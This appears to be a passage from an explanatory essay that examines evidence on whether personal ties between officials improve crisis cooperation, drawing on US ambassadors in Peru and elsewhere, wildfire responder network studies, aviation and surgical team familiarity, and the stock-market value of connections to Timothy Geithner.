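Jones deserves credit for the arrangement if Siracusa remembered it correctly, but Siracusa was a former deputy praising his old boss in an interview, so his account needs checking. The details don't point strongly to a personal tie. Jones made the arrangement early in his posting, before he had time to build long friendships. It also seems to have relied on visits by embassy staff, who went to the port on behalf of the office.

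The second issue was Peru's plan to nationalize the American-owned International Petroleum Company. President Fernando Belaúnde had promised this when he took office, and domestic politics pushed him to do it without compensation. Jones fought in Washington to have aid withheld only when talks broke down and released when they resumed. In October 1968 the army overthrew Belaúnde, and General Juan Velasco took over. Members of Congress and some officials wanted to suspend aid and break off relations. Jones successfully argued for recognizing the new government.

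Under Malis's own theory, a competent stranger would probably have argued the same. He thinks ambassadors tend to care more than other officials about good relations with their host country, partly because that is their job. The coup also matters for the definition of a tie, because it removed Belaúnde, and whatever personal ties Jones had with him no longer reached the president's office. Malis describes no dealings between Jones and Velasco before the coup.

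At their first meeting afterwards, Velasco was eager to explain himself to Jones and asked for "help and understanding" from the United States. Richard Nixon became president on 20 January 1969, and the White House soon told Jones he wouldn't be staying much longer. When Jones next saw Velasco, the general seemed "ill at ease and harassed" and would not discuss anything of substance. Diplomatic cables from the time confirm that the Peruvians expected Jones to go.

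Jones had not changed between the two meetings, and the Peruvians knew him slightly better at the second. But he had lost his future in the post, which supports Malis's view that an ambassador's influence comes largely from the office. The politics had changed as well. Velasco's government had expropriated the oil company's refinery, and unless the two sides settled, cuts to aid and to Peru's sugar quota would begin automatically on 9 April. Nixon showed no sign of moving the date. This pressure would have been enough to make Velasco look harassed whoever he was meeting.

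On 13 February, while Jones was still ambassador, the Peruvian navy fired on two American fishing boats and seized them. If his personal relationships had been keeping the peace, they should have kept doing so until he left. This is a hoop test, though a weak one, because such disputes were rare anyway. Suppose the chance of a quiet end to his posting was 95% if his relationships were keeping the peace and 85% if they weren't. Someone who had thought it 50% likely that they were should lower that to 25% after the seizures.

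A defender of personal ties could reply that friendship works only while the friend has influence at home. That may well be right, but it is a new claim. TASO quotes Bennett and Checkel's warning against "just so" stories, which explain away one awkward fact at a time. The more a claim changes, the more important it is to test what the new version predicts. This one predicts that an influential ambassador who knew nobody in Lima would do worse than Jones had done in his best years.

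The Peruvians wanted a negotiator who was an "important man in US government circles", clearly the president's personal representative, with wide freedom to negotiate. These criteria concerned his standing and authority, not whether they had met him. The day after the seizures, Henry Kissinger suggested that Nixon consider sending such a person, and Nixon soon appointed John Irwin, an influential Republican lawyer. Velasco received the news with "apparent enthusiasm". Malis reports no earlier acquaintance between Irwin and Velasco.

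Irwin comes close to being the competent stranger. On 4 April he told Washington that punishing Peru would strengthen its rulers and their nationalism. Jones had said nearly the same on 19 January, and nobody had acted on it. After Irwin's report, the administration put off the sanctions and accepted a much worse deal than it had first demanded.

Irwin's standing with Nixon may have made the difference, though that would be a relationship between the envoy and his own president. But the two reports also differed in timing. Jones wrote on the last full day of the Johnson administration, and Irwin wrote five days before the deadline, after weeks of what one American official called "brinkmanship". Even an unknown adviser might have had a hearing by then.

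Malis thinks it reasonable to suppose that Nixon would have avoided the armed dispute by following Jones's advice, but finds it harder to say whether Nixon would plausibly have listened to a Johnson appointee. Fearon's cotenability problem arises again here, because to keep Jones in Lima with real influence, we have to imagine a change in Nixon's attitude to him. A Nixon that open to advice might have handled Peru differently whoever the ambassador was.

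Jones's departure gives the best evidence of how much he mattered personally. At their farewell meeting, Velasco worried that Washington had not yet named a successor. Jones vouched for his deputy, who would run the embassy in the meantime, but this didn't seem to reassure the general. Velasco apparently preferred a newcomer with the rank of ambassador to someone already on the spot. He may also have taken the vacancy as a sign of American displeasure, which would again be a concern about the office or the politics rather than about Jones.

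Jones's successors managed the same issues quietly for the rest of Nixon's presidency. Newcomers to his post could therefore do what he had done, although by then Nixon had given way on the sanctions and there was less to dispute. They may also have made friends in Lima. If so, they did it quickly, which would count against the saying that nobody can surge trust.

Malis adds that the United States and Peru had four armed disputes over territorial waters after the Second World War, and that three of them coincided with a change of ambassador. Several ambassadors would have been involved, so the pattern concerns the office more than Jones. It is also weaker than it looks, because about 43% of yearly observations in Malis's data include a change or a vacancy in the post. If each dispute had a 43% chance of coinciding with one, and ambassadors had no effect, at least three of the four would do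 so about 21% of the time.

Together, the office and the politics can explain nearly everything that happened in 1969. Jones's skill may well explain why the early arrangement existed, but no step clearly required someone who already knew the people on the other side.

### Invented probabilities and overlooked rivals

One can object that researchers make up the numbers they put on evidence like this, because nobody has counted how often a decisive friendship leaves a written record. The choice of numbers also affects the conclusion. If the smoking-gun record in the table had a 10% chance of turning up without the tie, rather than 3%, finding it would raise a 50% belief to 75% instead of 91%.

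Researchers who favour explicit probabilities reply that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence implicitly assumes some. Fairfield and Charman, in *Formal Bayesian process tracing*, describe a growing movement in political science that treats Bayesian reasoning as the foundation of process tracing and hopes to make such assumptions easier to see. Writing down the numbers also helps check whether the reasoning is consistent. A reader who goes from 30% to 90% confident that ties mattered after one anecdote has treated that anecdote as 21 times as likely if ties mattered than if they didn't. For the invented memoir considered earlier, that ratio was about 1.29.

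This is a good answer to people who think they can avoid assumptions, but it doesn't show that explicit numbers lead to better conclusions. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett judged that the explicit method "holds promise, but not yet proof". A researcher who knows how the crisis ended may also choose numbers that fit the outcome. To reduce this risk, she could write the numbers down before opening the archive, or ask colleagues who don't know the outcome to choose them.

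Overlooked explanations are a more serious problem. The chance of finding the evidence "if ties didn't matter" is an average over all the other explanations, but the researcher can only include those she has thought of. Suppose she gives ties 50%, an existing plan 30% and politics 20%. She expects the smoking-gun record 30% of the time if ties were responsible, 1% if the plan was and 6% if politics was. The chance of the record without ties is then 3%, and finding it raises her confidence in ties to 91%, as before. But perhaps the official had already changed his mind and used his friend's call as an excuse, which would leave the same record 30% of the time. If she had given that explanation 10% at the start and scaled the others down to make room, her confidence in ties would have risen only to 76%.

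The calculation also treats the explanations as rivals, which they may not be. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) credits Zaks with pointing out that a test depends on how the two hypotheses are related. Confirming one refutes the other if only one can be true, but doesn't test the other if both can contribute to the outcome independently. A plan and a friendship could both have helped San Francisco in 1989, so finding the plan would not show that Frank Jordan's friends didn't help.

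Evidence that Jones's office mattered in Lima doesn't by itself show that his acquaintances didn't matter. The evidence against their importance is that seizures happened while he was still there and that his successors managed without him. His ties could still have had a small effect, such as making some telephone calls unnecessary and perhaps preventing the seizure of a boat or two, but we can't measure that effect from a single case.

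## Measuring ties before the crisis begins

A small effect of that kind might show up across many relationships, but to look for it, researchers have to know who knew whom when the crisis began. They usually ask the people involved after it has ended. By then, two officials who met on the first day may have shared a command post for two weeks, and they may report that they were close before the crisis. People whose cooperation went badly may understate how well they knew each other beforehand, much as the adults who read about Sofia and Daniel's breakup rated the couple's relationship lower.

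Errors like these can make ties appear to affect cooperation when they don't. Suppose 100 pairs of acquaintances and 100 pairs of strangers work together in a flood, and 60 pairs in each group cooperate smoothly. Afterwards, a quarter of the stranger pairs who cooperated smoothly say they had known each other before, and a tenth of the acquaintance pairs who had trouble say they hadn't. The researcher counts 111 pairs of acquaintances, of whom 75 cooperated smoothly (68%), and 89 pairs of strangers, of whom 45 did (51%). She reports a gap of 17 points, although the ties made no difference.

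Recording personal ties before a crisis prevents hindsight bias, because nobody can adjust an answer to fit an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But researchers don't know in advance where a crisis will happen.

### Mapping the network before the fire

Faas, Velez and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological considerations in pre- and post-emergency network identification and data collection*, give this as the reason researchers often study disaster response in retrospect. Many researchers reconstruct who worked with whom from official situation reports and the news. Louise Comfort and Naim Kapucu found 456 organizations this way in the response to September 11 in New York, but a situation report is unlikely to record whether two officials had met before. Mutual-aid agreements exist before a disaster, but they mostly cover fire crews and leave out local government offices and utilities. Earlier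 research also suggested that plans and agreements can be a poor guide to who ends up working together.

Wildfires are easier to anticipate than earthquakes because they return to the same kinds of places. Faas and colleagues began with 137 fire-prone ranger districts in 33 National Forests in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington. They looked for towns within twelve miles of a forest boundary, since fires in 2011 had forced evacuations up to roughly that distance. Then they asked 134 Forest Service fire management officers in interviews whether each town was at risk, because a river or canyon can protect a town that looks exposed on a map. This left 109 counties.

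For each county, the researchers listed the people who would probably have to deal with a large fire together, such as the sheriff, the fire chief, the emergency manager, the mayor and the district ranger. The lists included 1,781 people in local and state organizations and 747 in the Forest Service. The researchers corrected the lists every week between November 2012 and April 2013 because people kept retiring and changing jobs.

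Each person on a list received a survey naming the others. For each name, they said whether they knew the person, meaning the two had dealt with each other several times at work or outside it, and whether they were confident the person would go out of their way to help if a wildfire broke out. The second question comes close to what people mean when they say a relationship mattered, because it is about help beyond what the job requires.

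The researchers also gave identification numbers to both people and posts. If voters replaced a sheriff between the survey and the fire, the data would show a new person in the same office. This makes it possible to separate a personal tie from a working link between two offices. When the fires came, the researchers did find newly elected sheriffs and retired rangers on their lists, another example of Holdeman's "Emergency Manager's Curse."

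From May to September 2013 they checked fire reports every day. They included a fire if it had burned on Forest Service land and met three of four further conditions:

- a certified team had come in to manage it
- it threatened homes or other things of significant value
- it had led to evacuations or road closures
- it involved several jurisdictions

Twenty-one fires qualified. Once crews had contained about half of a fire, the researchers contacted its commander. They surveyed the management team by phone before it moved on to another fire, and everyone else by email.

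The researchers chose fires by size and danger, without regard to how well anyone worked together, so they avoided favouring success stories. But like any list of crises, theirs misses trouble that friends dealt with early, such as a fire that neighbours put out while it was small.

The design also takes a lot of work. The researchers surveyed 109 counties, and the fires they studied reached 54. The first survey took about 45 minutes to complete. Among people in local organizations, 43% answered it, and 37% of those involved in the fires answered the second one. Comparing a person's ties before a fire with that person's experience during it requires answers to both surveys. If answering one were unrelated to answering the other, only about 16% of people would have answered both. The true share is probably higher, since people who answer one survey are more likely to answer the next, but Faas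 and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps made it hard to calculate measures of whole networks in many places.

Accounts of the project differ on how many people answered after the fires. Faas and colleagues count 456 responses from 982 people, or 46%. In the project's final report, *Relational Risk Assessment and Management*, Nowell, Steelman and McCaffrey count 511 from 885, or 58%.

### Whom responders expected to rely on

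When a fire grows too large for local crews, an incident management team takes over. The team usually comes from outside the area and may know little about it, so someone has to connect the team with local agencies. Faas, Velez and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of preference and practice*, compared the people local leaders expected to make these connections with the people who made them.

Before the season, the researchers asked leaders to imagine that such a team had arrived and wanted one person to explain local conditions, contacts and politics. The leaders named up to three people they would trust to do this. After the fires, the researchers asked local responders to name people who had been particularly helpful to them in working with the team. The comparison covers 159 respondents from 134 agencies in 19 counties included in both surveys.

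| | Expected before the season (244 nominations) | Named after the fires (117 nominations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire services | 40% | under 10% |
| Federal land agencies | 13% | 34% |
| Members of the outside team itself | not an option | 34% |

Before the season, 45% of respondents named somebody from their own kind of agency, but after the fires 3% did. Similarly, when asked separately who had kept the various agencies coordinated, 7% named their own kind.

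More than half of the earlier nominations included a person's name, so many leaders had a particular person in mind. But the researchers compared kinds of agency, not individuals, so we can't tell from their figures whether a sheriff turned to the person she had named. Some of the change also has ordinary causes. Being trusted as a liaison is different from being helpful to one respondent. Municipal governments supplied 69 of the nominations before the season and only three afterwards, so the mix of people answering had changed. Since every fire in the sample burned on Forest Service land, rangers were probably involved from the first hours, while fire chiefs were busy protecting houses.

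Even after these allowances, the result makes it harder to decide whom to befriend before a crisis, because people seem to build ties with those who resemble them and then need somebody else. A mayor who spent the spring getting to know the fire chief could easily have found in August that the chief had no time, and that she needed the district ranger or a stranger on the outside team.

Nowell and colleagues interpret the mismatch as a waste of existing trust, and suggest that communities find ways to use the people whom others already rely on. The mismatch could equally mean that the job didn't require existing trust. To decide between these readings, a researcher would have to check whether the fires went better where the trusted people did act as go-betweens. Faas and colleagues compared expectations with practice, which doesn't answer that question.

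### Whether familiar people communicate better

Nowell and Steelman (2015), in *Communication under Fire*, studied a question closer to the tie effect. They asked whether, during three large wildfires in the American Southwest, responders who already knew each other communicated more often and with less trouble than those who didn't. They also considered whether two people came from similar organizations or did similar jobs during the fire.

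Responders who had known each other better reported communicating more often and with less trouble. Prior familiarity also had a stronger influence than similar roles. Strangers with similar roles had the most trouble, more than strangers with different roles. *Communication Under Fire* (2016), a summary for fire managers from the Northwest Fire Science Consortium, suggests that two people with similar jobs may assume they understand a situation in the same way, and so skip explanations they would give to someone from another kind of agency.

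Nowell and Steelman probably measured familiarity after the fires. Both also worked on the four-state project, whose data Faas and colleagues later described as the first they knew of to cover networks both before and during such events. They would be unlikely to write this if Nowell and Steelman's earlier study had already done so. The link between familiarity and good communication could therefore come partly from how people remembered their ties afterward, as in the invented flood.

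Faulty memory is a poorer explanation for the trouble between strangers in similar roles. If people who had communicated badly understated how well they had known each other, they should have done so whatever their roles were, which wouldn't obviously make similar strangers look worse than dissimilar ones. Another explanation is that people expect more from somebody in their own line of work and judge the same misunderstanding more harshly.

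The Consortium concludes that building relationships before the fire season may make the response more effective, which goes well beyond what the researchers measured. Responders reported how often they communicated and how much room for improvement they saw, but the study did not measure whether better communication saved homes or lives. In terms of the four-step mechanism set out earlier, the study is decent evidence that a tie leads to easier contact, but much weaker evidence about cooperation or the outcome.

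Familiar pairs may also have had easier things to discuss. People who know each other tend to work in the same area, while a local official and a member of the outside team are usually strangers and have to settle the hardest matters, such as who is in charge.

The summary also advises responders who don't know each other to communicate clearly and make no assumptions, however similar their jobs. If that advice works, it would close some of the gap between acquaintances and strangers without anyone forming ties before the crisis.

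Nowell and colleagues interviewed 24 experienced fire managers, who had worked on an estimated 824 fires of the largest class, about warning signs of communication problems. The managers more often had trouble because of a fire's severity and the political attention it attracted than because of turf battles or old grudges, but they found the relationship problems among the hardest to handle. This fits the idea that ties make little difference in most fires and a lot in a few, though the evidence rests on the managers' recollections.

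### Sweden and Canada

Örjan Bodin and Daniel Nohrstedt studied a large Swedish wildfire. They interviewed 16 people who had taken part in the acute phase, then used the interviews to design a survey for 129 people in the operational headquarters and four of the most affected municipalities. Faas and colleagues consider this study the closest to their own approach, but point out that it covered only what happened after the fire started and left out firefighters and others who worked directly on suppression. Bodin and Nohrstedt (2022), *Corrigendum to “Formation and performance of collaborative disaster management networks”*, corrects their original 2016 article, so anyone who uses its figures should read both.

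In *Choose your collaborators wisely* (2022), which covers wildfire responders in Sweden and Canada, having more collaborators did not make a responder more effective. Collaboration helped when people were working on the same task, and it also helped to have one person handle two tasks that depended on each other. An official arranging buses for an evacuation probably gains more from talking to others arranging buses than from having ten friends elsewhere in the response.

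Earlier relationships did matter in one way. Where the chain of command was unclear, or responders had no recent experience of disasters or had not worked together before, effectiveness rose only when several people collaborated across several interdependent tasks. Earlier relationships, like clear command or recent experience, may let people manage with simpler arrangements. If so, they are most useful where command is unclear and responders lack recent experience. This finding does not support the idea that an official should collect as many contacts as possible.

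After the 2014 fire in Västmanland, Sweden, and the 2016 fire around Fort McMurray, Canada, researchers gave people in each coordinating organization a list of names and asked whom they had worked with before and during the fire. The Canadians reported about 14 earlier ties each, and the Swedes about seven. Of the ties the Canadians used during the fire, 18% were new, compared with 46% in Sweden. The Canadians also rated their collaboration more highly.

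That seems to favour ties, but Canada also had a standing command system and an operations centre staffed around the clock, while the Swedes put together a headquarters during the fire. With one fire in each country, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Responders in both countries also left more than 40% of their earlier ties unused, and reported, on average, that they had done well or better at contacting the people they needed. In Sweden many of those contacts were new, so strangers could evidently find each other under pressure, although it is harder to trust a stranger than to find one.

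### Who judges how the response went

Recording ties before a crisis does not improve the measure of how the crisis went. After the 2013 fires, the researchers had people rate 27 aspects of the response on five-point scales, covering evacuation, coordination, shelter, public information and road closures. Nowell and colleagues found that people at the same fire disagreed so widely that they questioned whether a network has a single level of performance. Members of the outside teams gave higher ratings than county officials and host agencies did. People who thought one part had gone badly were also more likely to rate the other parts lower.

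Measuring ties before a crisis doesn't remove the bias that arises when the same person rates both the tie and the outcome. An optimistic person may report in April that all his colleagues would go out of their way for him, and in September that the response went very well. His answers will be correlated whether or not his colleagues made any difference. It would be better to ask one person about the tie and have someone else, preferably from another agency, rate the outcome.

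Researchers could instead measure outcomes by damage. The Elk Complex, a group of fires in Idaho in August 2013, threatened more than 480 structures and destroyed 38. A group of fires near John Day, Oregon, in the same month threatened several hundred and destroyed one outbuilding. But wind, terrain and the dryness of the forest probably explain more of that difference than personal ties do.

Such differences would average out over enough fires, but 21 is too few. Suppose the responders had strong ties at 11 of the fires and weak ties at ten, and that strong ties raise the chance of saving every home from 50% to 70%, a very large effect. Even if ties had no effect and the chance were 50% at every fire, luck alone would produce a gap of 20 points or more in favour of strong ties about 19% of the time. An effect of five points might still be worth having, but it would be too small to detect.

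The project's researchers planned to observe some of this directly by shadowing commanders at four major fires, two in counties with a high capacity to respond and two in counties with a low one. Because of logistics and the timing of the fires, they did proper fieldwork at only two and made a short visit to a third.

### Crews and surgeons

Studies in aviation and surgery can measure outcomes without relying on participants' opinions of each other. In the 1980s, NASA researchers studying fatigue put airline crews through a demanding simulated flight. Some crews had just finished several days of flying together, while others came from days off. Despite their fatigue, the crews who had been flying together made fewer serious errors, apparently because they were used to working with each other.

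The tired crews had also flown more recently, which might explain their performance even without the tie. A test would compare pilots who had all just returned from a trip, some paired with the colleague they had flown with and others with a colleague from another crew.

Even if familiarity was the cause, the pilots had gained it in a few days at work. That is a good argument for practising together, but it gives rather weak support to the saying that nobody can surge trust, and it doesn't show that friendship outside the cockpit would have helped.

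In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed major airline accidents in which the crew's actions played a part. Among the accidents for which it had the information, most happened on the captain and first officer's first day flying together. Whether this suggests that new pairings are more prone to accidents depends on how often crews are on their first day together when nothing goes wrong.

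To work out how risky a crew's first day together is, we need to know what share of all flying happens on first days, as well as what share of accidents. Suppose, in round numbers, that 70% of accidents happen on first days. If first days make up 25% of all flying, a first-day flight is seven times as risky as a later one (0.70/0.25 = 2.8, against 0.30/0.75 = 0.4). If they make up half of all flying, it is about 2.3 times as risky. If airlines reshuffle crews so often that first days make up 70% of flying, there is no extra risk.

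The management researchers Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano compared the same heart surgeons' results at different hospitals. A surgeon's patients did better at a hospital when the surgeon had recently done more operations there, but more operations elsewhere brought no clear benefit. General skill can't explain this difference, because a surgeon brings the same skill to each hospital.

A surgeon who moves to another hospital leaves behind particular nurses and anaesthetists, and knowing them would be a personal tie. The surgeon also leaves a familiar operating theatre, its equipment and the hospital's aftercare routines, all of which a replacement could learn. Moving a surgeon to an unfamiliar hospital together with the usual team would help separate the effect of the people from that of the place.

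## Natural experiments that cut or create ties

Researchers can't assign friendships to officials, but they can use *natural experiments*, in which something unrelated to the outcome decides who has a tie. A tour of duty might end on schedule, a senator might die, or a lottery might give two strangers neighbouring offices. If the event really is unrelated to the outcome, officials with and without the tie should be equally skilled and senior on average. That removes the confounders that bias ordinary comparisons, including those nobody measured.

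### From a lottery to an effect

Such events usually change the chance of a tie without fully determining whether it exists. Researchers can still use them as *instruments*. An instrument makes a tie more or less likely, is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the tie.

Suppose a legislature assigns offices by lottery. Among pairs of new members, 60% of neighbours become friends, compared with 20% of other pairs. In a later crisis, 54% of the neighbouring pairs work together well, compared with 50% of the others. Easygoing people make more friends and also cooperate more, but the lottery assigns offices regardless of temperament, so comparing neighbours with other pairs is fair.

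The neighbours' advantage is 4 points, but the lottery created only 40 extra friendships per hundred pairs. If those friendships account for the whole advantage, each raised a pair's chance of working well together by 10 points on average (4 / 0.40). This estimate applies to pairs who became friends because of the lottery and may not hold for pairs who would have become friends anyway.

The division also magnifies errors. If neighbours gain 2 of the 4 points simply because they can talk across a corridor, friendship accounts for only the other 2, and its effect is 5 points instead of 10.

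### Ambassadors who leave on schedule

The research behind the case of Peru in 1969 is mainly a natural experiment of this kind. Malis compared countries with which the United States had normal diplomatic relations, from 1960 to 2010 for militarized disputes and from 1960 to 2014 for trade. He counted a turnover in any year when the ambassador's post was vacant, however briefly. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force short of war, so the category includes seizures of fishing boats.

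The United States entered a new dispute with a given country in 1.90% of years with an ambassador turnover and 0.97% of years without one. This difference proves little, because governments don't change ambassadors at random. Washington may withdraw an ambassador because it expects trouble, which would make turnovers look harmful. It may also respond to expected trouble by keeping an ambassador in place or filling a vacancy quickly, which would make turnovers look harmless.

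Malis's instrument was the arrival of an ambassador three years earlier. The State Department normally leaves ambassadors in a post for about three years, so an arrival in 1980 makes a turnover likely in 1983, and officials in 1980 would have found it hard to plan around a dispute in 1983. Across 6,279 country-years (one country in one year), an arrival three years earlier raised the chance of a turnover by 24.6 percentage points, after adjusting for the country, the year, past vacancies and other factors. This *first stage*, the link between the instrument and turnover, was strong. Its F-statistic was 161, and researchers usually worry about values below about 10.

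An arrival three years earlier also raised the chance of a new dispute by a little over half a percentage point. Dividing by 0.246, as in the lottery example, gives an effect of about 2.2 points for each turnover, with a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 4.4. The effect is large next to the 1% base rate, but the estimate rests on only 86 country-years with a dispute. Estimated the same way, a turnover cut American exports to the country by about 10%, with a standard error of about 4 points.

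Malis's data include every year without a dispute, which a list of crises would leave out, so the absence of a dispute counts as a good result. But he studied only whether disputes began and made no prediction about how they ended, so his figures don't show whether ambassadors help once a crisis has begun.

He also checked the instrument. Arrivals were almost unrelated to a country's characteristics, such as its wealth, military strength and past disputes, apart from its recent history of vacancies. He then ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist. If an arrival raises the risk of a dispute only because the ambassador leaves three years later, the risk should not rise two or four years after the arrival. It rose only in the third year. To produce this pattern by manipulating appointments, officials would have had to foresee disputes exactly three years ahead.

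The placebo test could miss a small effect that lasts beyond the third year. Two years after an arrival, and again in the fourth year, the comparison group includes countries whose ambassador arrived three years before and is now leaving. If turnovers cause disputes, these departures slightly raise the comparison group's risk in both placebo years.

An arrival could also affect disputes by another route, but a valid instrument affects the outcome only through the thing it changes. Malis found that countries with an arrival three years earlier had about ten fewer weeks of vacancy in total over the two years before the turnover. Their ambassadors also had about 187 more days of experience at the start of the turnover year. He argued that both should improve relations, which would make his estimate too small.

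The simpler method, which compares turnover years with other years after adjusting for known differences, gave an increase of only 0.9 points. Malis offered two explanations for the gap between this and the 2.2-point estimate. Washington may avoid vacancies where they would do the most harm, which would make the simpler estimate too low. Or the countries that keep closely to the three-year schedule may depend more on their ambassador. These countries received fewer presidential visits and were less often in a free-trade agreement with the United States. If they do depend more on their ambassador, the larger estimate wouldn't apply to a close ally whose leader can phone the president.

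### What leaves with the ambassador

When an ambassador leaves, the embassy loses personal ties, such as any friendships the ambassador had with ministers in the host country. It also loses someone who knows the country, expects to stay, and holds a presidential appointment. The design measures the combined effect of these losses.

As in Peru, Malis's explanation rests on the ambassador's influence in Washington, not on friendship abroad. An acting official has less influence there, so the host government has less reason to trust the official's promises. Malis also draws on the political scientist Gertz's argument that ambassadors help American investors by linking their complaints to the wider diplomatic relationship. An ambassador could do this without personal friendships.

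Two of the Canadian episodes he describes fit this explanation. In 1994, talks over Pacific salmon stalled while American boats kept fishing, and Canada threatened to obstruct the sea route between Washington State and Alaska. The ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to cap the American catch and talked senators out of inflaming the dispute, and the talks continued. Blanchard left in spring 1996, and the post was still empty in May 1997, when the Canadian coast guard seized American boats. Canada had lost someone who could persuade the White House to limit fishing. Nothing in the account suggests that his replacement had to be an old friend of the Canadian fisheries minister.

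The Egyptian case gives more support to the view that personal ties matter. Lucius Battle arrived as ambassador in September 1964, having never served in the region. In December, before he and President Gamal Abdel Nasser had held a substantive meeting, the Egyptian air force shot down an American oil company's plane and killed its two pilots. Battle later got on well with Nasser and with the editor of the country's leading newspaper, and he regularly sought Nasser out to explain hostile remarks in Congress before Nasser could respond to them. Relations stayed fairly steady for two years, and when Battle left, Nasser said he had run out of patience.

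Food aid, rather than friendship, may have kept the peace. Battle had won a resumption of the aid, in short instalments that he proposed so that Egypt would keep remembering its value. A stranger offering the same aid might have done as well. Battle also formed the tie after taking up the post, while relations were bad, so the case doesn't support the claim that trust has to exist before the trouble starts.

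John Wolf's experience as ambassador to Malaysia in the early 1990s helps separate the effect of the person from that of the office. He said he had "discovered how useful it was to have the first name 'Ambassador'" when he phoned industry leaders and officials to promote the sale of American fighter jets. He hadn't had that access in his lower embassy jobs. His manner was the same in those jobs, so the access probably came from the title.

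*Status and Influence in the Foreign Policy Bureaucracy* (Malis 2023) uses the same rotation schedule and provides further evidence about the office. Embassies under acting officials sent fewer cables, and the drop was concentrated in politically sensitive ones. Acting officials were far less likely to meet or phone the president. Countries without an ambassador in place were also less likely to receive a presidential visit, appear in a written presidential order or sign an agreement with the United States. These outcomes concern attention in Washington, not how well anyone in the embassy knew the host government.

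The same paper describes a handover that could separate the effect of ties from that of status. An ambassador's deputy usually serves for the whole posting and then runs the embassy during the vacancy, which has a median length of 98 days. When the new ambassador arrives, the deputy is usually replaced. So the host government first deals with someone it knows who lacks a presidential appointment, and then with someone who has the appointment but may know nobody there. Disputes should be most likely after the new team arrives if personal ties prevent them, and during the vacancy if status does.

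Malis's main estimates can't settle this, because his measure of turnover combines both periods. His instrument doesn't help much either, because an arrival three years earlier lengthens the vacancy by only about 21 days on average. Peru's General Velasco seemed to worry more about the vacancy than about a newcomer. Disputes also didn't rise in the fourth year, when new ambassadors would still have had few friends, which is weak evidence that the vacancy matters more. But the risk would also have fallen if they had made enough friends within a few months.

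### Career diplomats and the president's friends

About a quarter of American embassies in the period had an ambassador from outside the career diplomatic service, often a political ally of the president. Malis suggests that the effect on disputes comes mainly from turnover among career ambassadors. A career ambassador's arrival raised the risk of a dispute three years later by 0.7 points (standard error 0.3), while a political ambassador's arrival raised it by 0.2 (standard error 0.5).

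These figures don't show that a career ambassador's departure does more harm. A political ambassador's departure is harder to predict from the date of arrival, because many leave when the presidency changes hands. The arrival of a political ambassador raised the chance of a turnover three years later by only 8.9 points, compared with 30.9 for a career ambassador. Dividing 0.7 by 0.309 and 0.2 by 0.089 gives about 2.3 points per turnover in both cases. When Malis split the sample by the type of ambassador a country had previously had, the estimates were again close, at 2.2 points for career ambassadors and 2.4 for political ones. But the standard error for the political group was 4.9, so the data provide almost no evidence about political ambassadors, though they provide a fair amount about career ones.

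In the split sample, the estimated fall in exports was about 8% for career ambassadors and larger but very uncertain for political ambassadors. Malis warns that Washington sends the two types to different countries, so even a clear difference wouldn't show which type does the job better.

The estimates are too imprecise to show whether losing an ambassador who is a friend of the president hurts more than losing a career diplomat. Morton Halperin and Priscilla Clapp, whom Malis cites, call an official's relationship with the president the most important influence on that official's power. If they are right, losing the friend should hurt more, unless the friend's inexperience cancels the advantage.

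### A nomination and the price of bank shares

An appointment can also change the value of a tie by giving one friend a more powerful post. By late 2008 Timothy Geithner knew many bankers from his time at the New York Fed. News that he would become Treasury secretary leaked at about 3 p.m. on Friday 21 November, and President-elect Barack Obama announced it the following Monday. In *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2013) used the news to estimate how much investors valued a connection to him.

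They started with 603 banks and financial firms listed on American stock exchanges, and measured connections in three ways:

- *Meetings.* Geithner's diary for January 2007 to January 2009 showed meetings with executives from 25 of the firms, including 34 with Citigroup.
- *Shared boards.* He had 52 links with 21 firms, mostly through the boards of non-profit organizations.
- *Location.* 45 firms had their headquarters in New York City, where he worked.

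Sixty-three firms were connected in at least one way, some in more than one. The measures vary in how well they capture a personal tie. A regulator meets the head of a large bank as part of his job, and a New York address shows only that two people could easily have met. Sitting on a charity's board together is better evidence of a personal tie. But any acquaintance Geithner had with these executives would go with him to the Treasury rather than pass to his successor at the New York Fed.

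The government rescued Citigroup on the Sunday between the leak and the announcement, so Acemoglu and colleagues dropped the 10% of firms whose shares had moved most closely with Citigroup's. This left only 15 firms with a meeting in the diary.

Connected firms also differed from the others in size, debt and sensitivity to the market. The researchers therefore compared each one with a weighted mix of unconnected firms whose daily returns had tracked its own over 250 earlier trading days. They then repeated the calculation for 5,000 randomly chosen groups of unconnected firms to see how large an effect chance could produce.

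This method showed no reliable gain in the hour between the leak and the market's close. By the end of Monday, firms in the diary had gained 6.0% more than their matches, and after ten trading days they had gained 12.4% more. The gap in raw returns over those ten days was 37 percentage points, which suggests how much the result depends on adjusting for other differences in such a volatile market.

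The 6% figure is more trustworthy than the 12% one. The researchers applied the method to 100 other trading days, when nothing in particular had happened to Geithner. Over short periods it produced about as many false positives as chance would, but over ten days it produced more. Ten days also leave more time for unrelated news.

A prediction market gave Geithner a 45% chance of the job on 15 November. If investors still believed that just before the leak, share prices already included 45% of the value of a connection to him, and the news added the other 55%. A 6% gain would then imply that the whole connection was worth about 11%. This assumes that the same firms would have gained nothing from another candidate's appointment, which is doubtful because Lawrence Summers, the next favourite, had nearly the same connections.

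On 13 January 2009 the Senate Finance Committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, which put his confirmation in doubt. Over the next four trading days, shares of firms in his diary did 7.9 percentage points worse than those of unconnected firms. They did better than the others on the day the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tax problem wouldn't stop his confirmation. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between firms, though, the estimates became imprecise, and some for New York firms had the wrong sign. The January results fit the idea that connections had value but add little to the evidence from November.

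Acemoglu and colleagues checked whether connected firms simply gained more from any good news about banks, and found no special gain in the days around the Bear Stearns rescue, the AIG bailout or the passage of the bank rescue law. The price of insurance against default also fell further for connected firms after Geithner's nomination, although only 27 firms had usable data. The findings still concern a single appointment and depend heavily on a few firms. Dropping the investment firm Blackstone made one of the simpler estimates for the first two days insignificant, but the matched estimate held.

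### The zero for Dick Cheney

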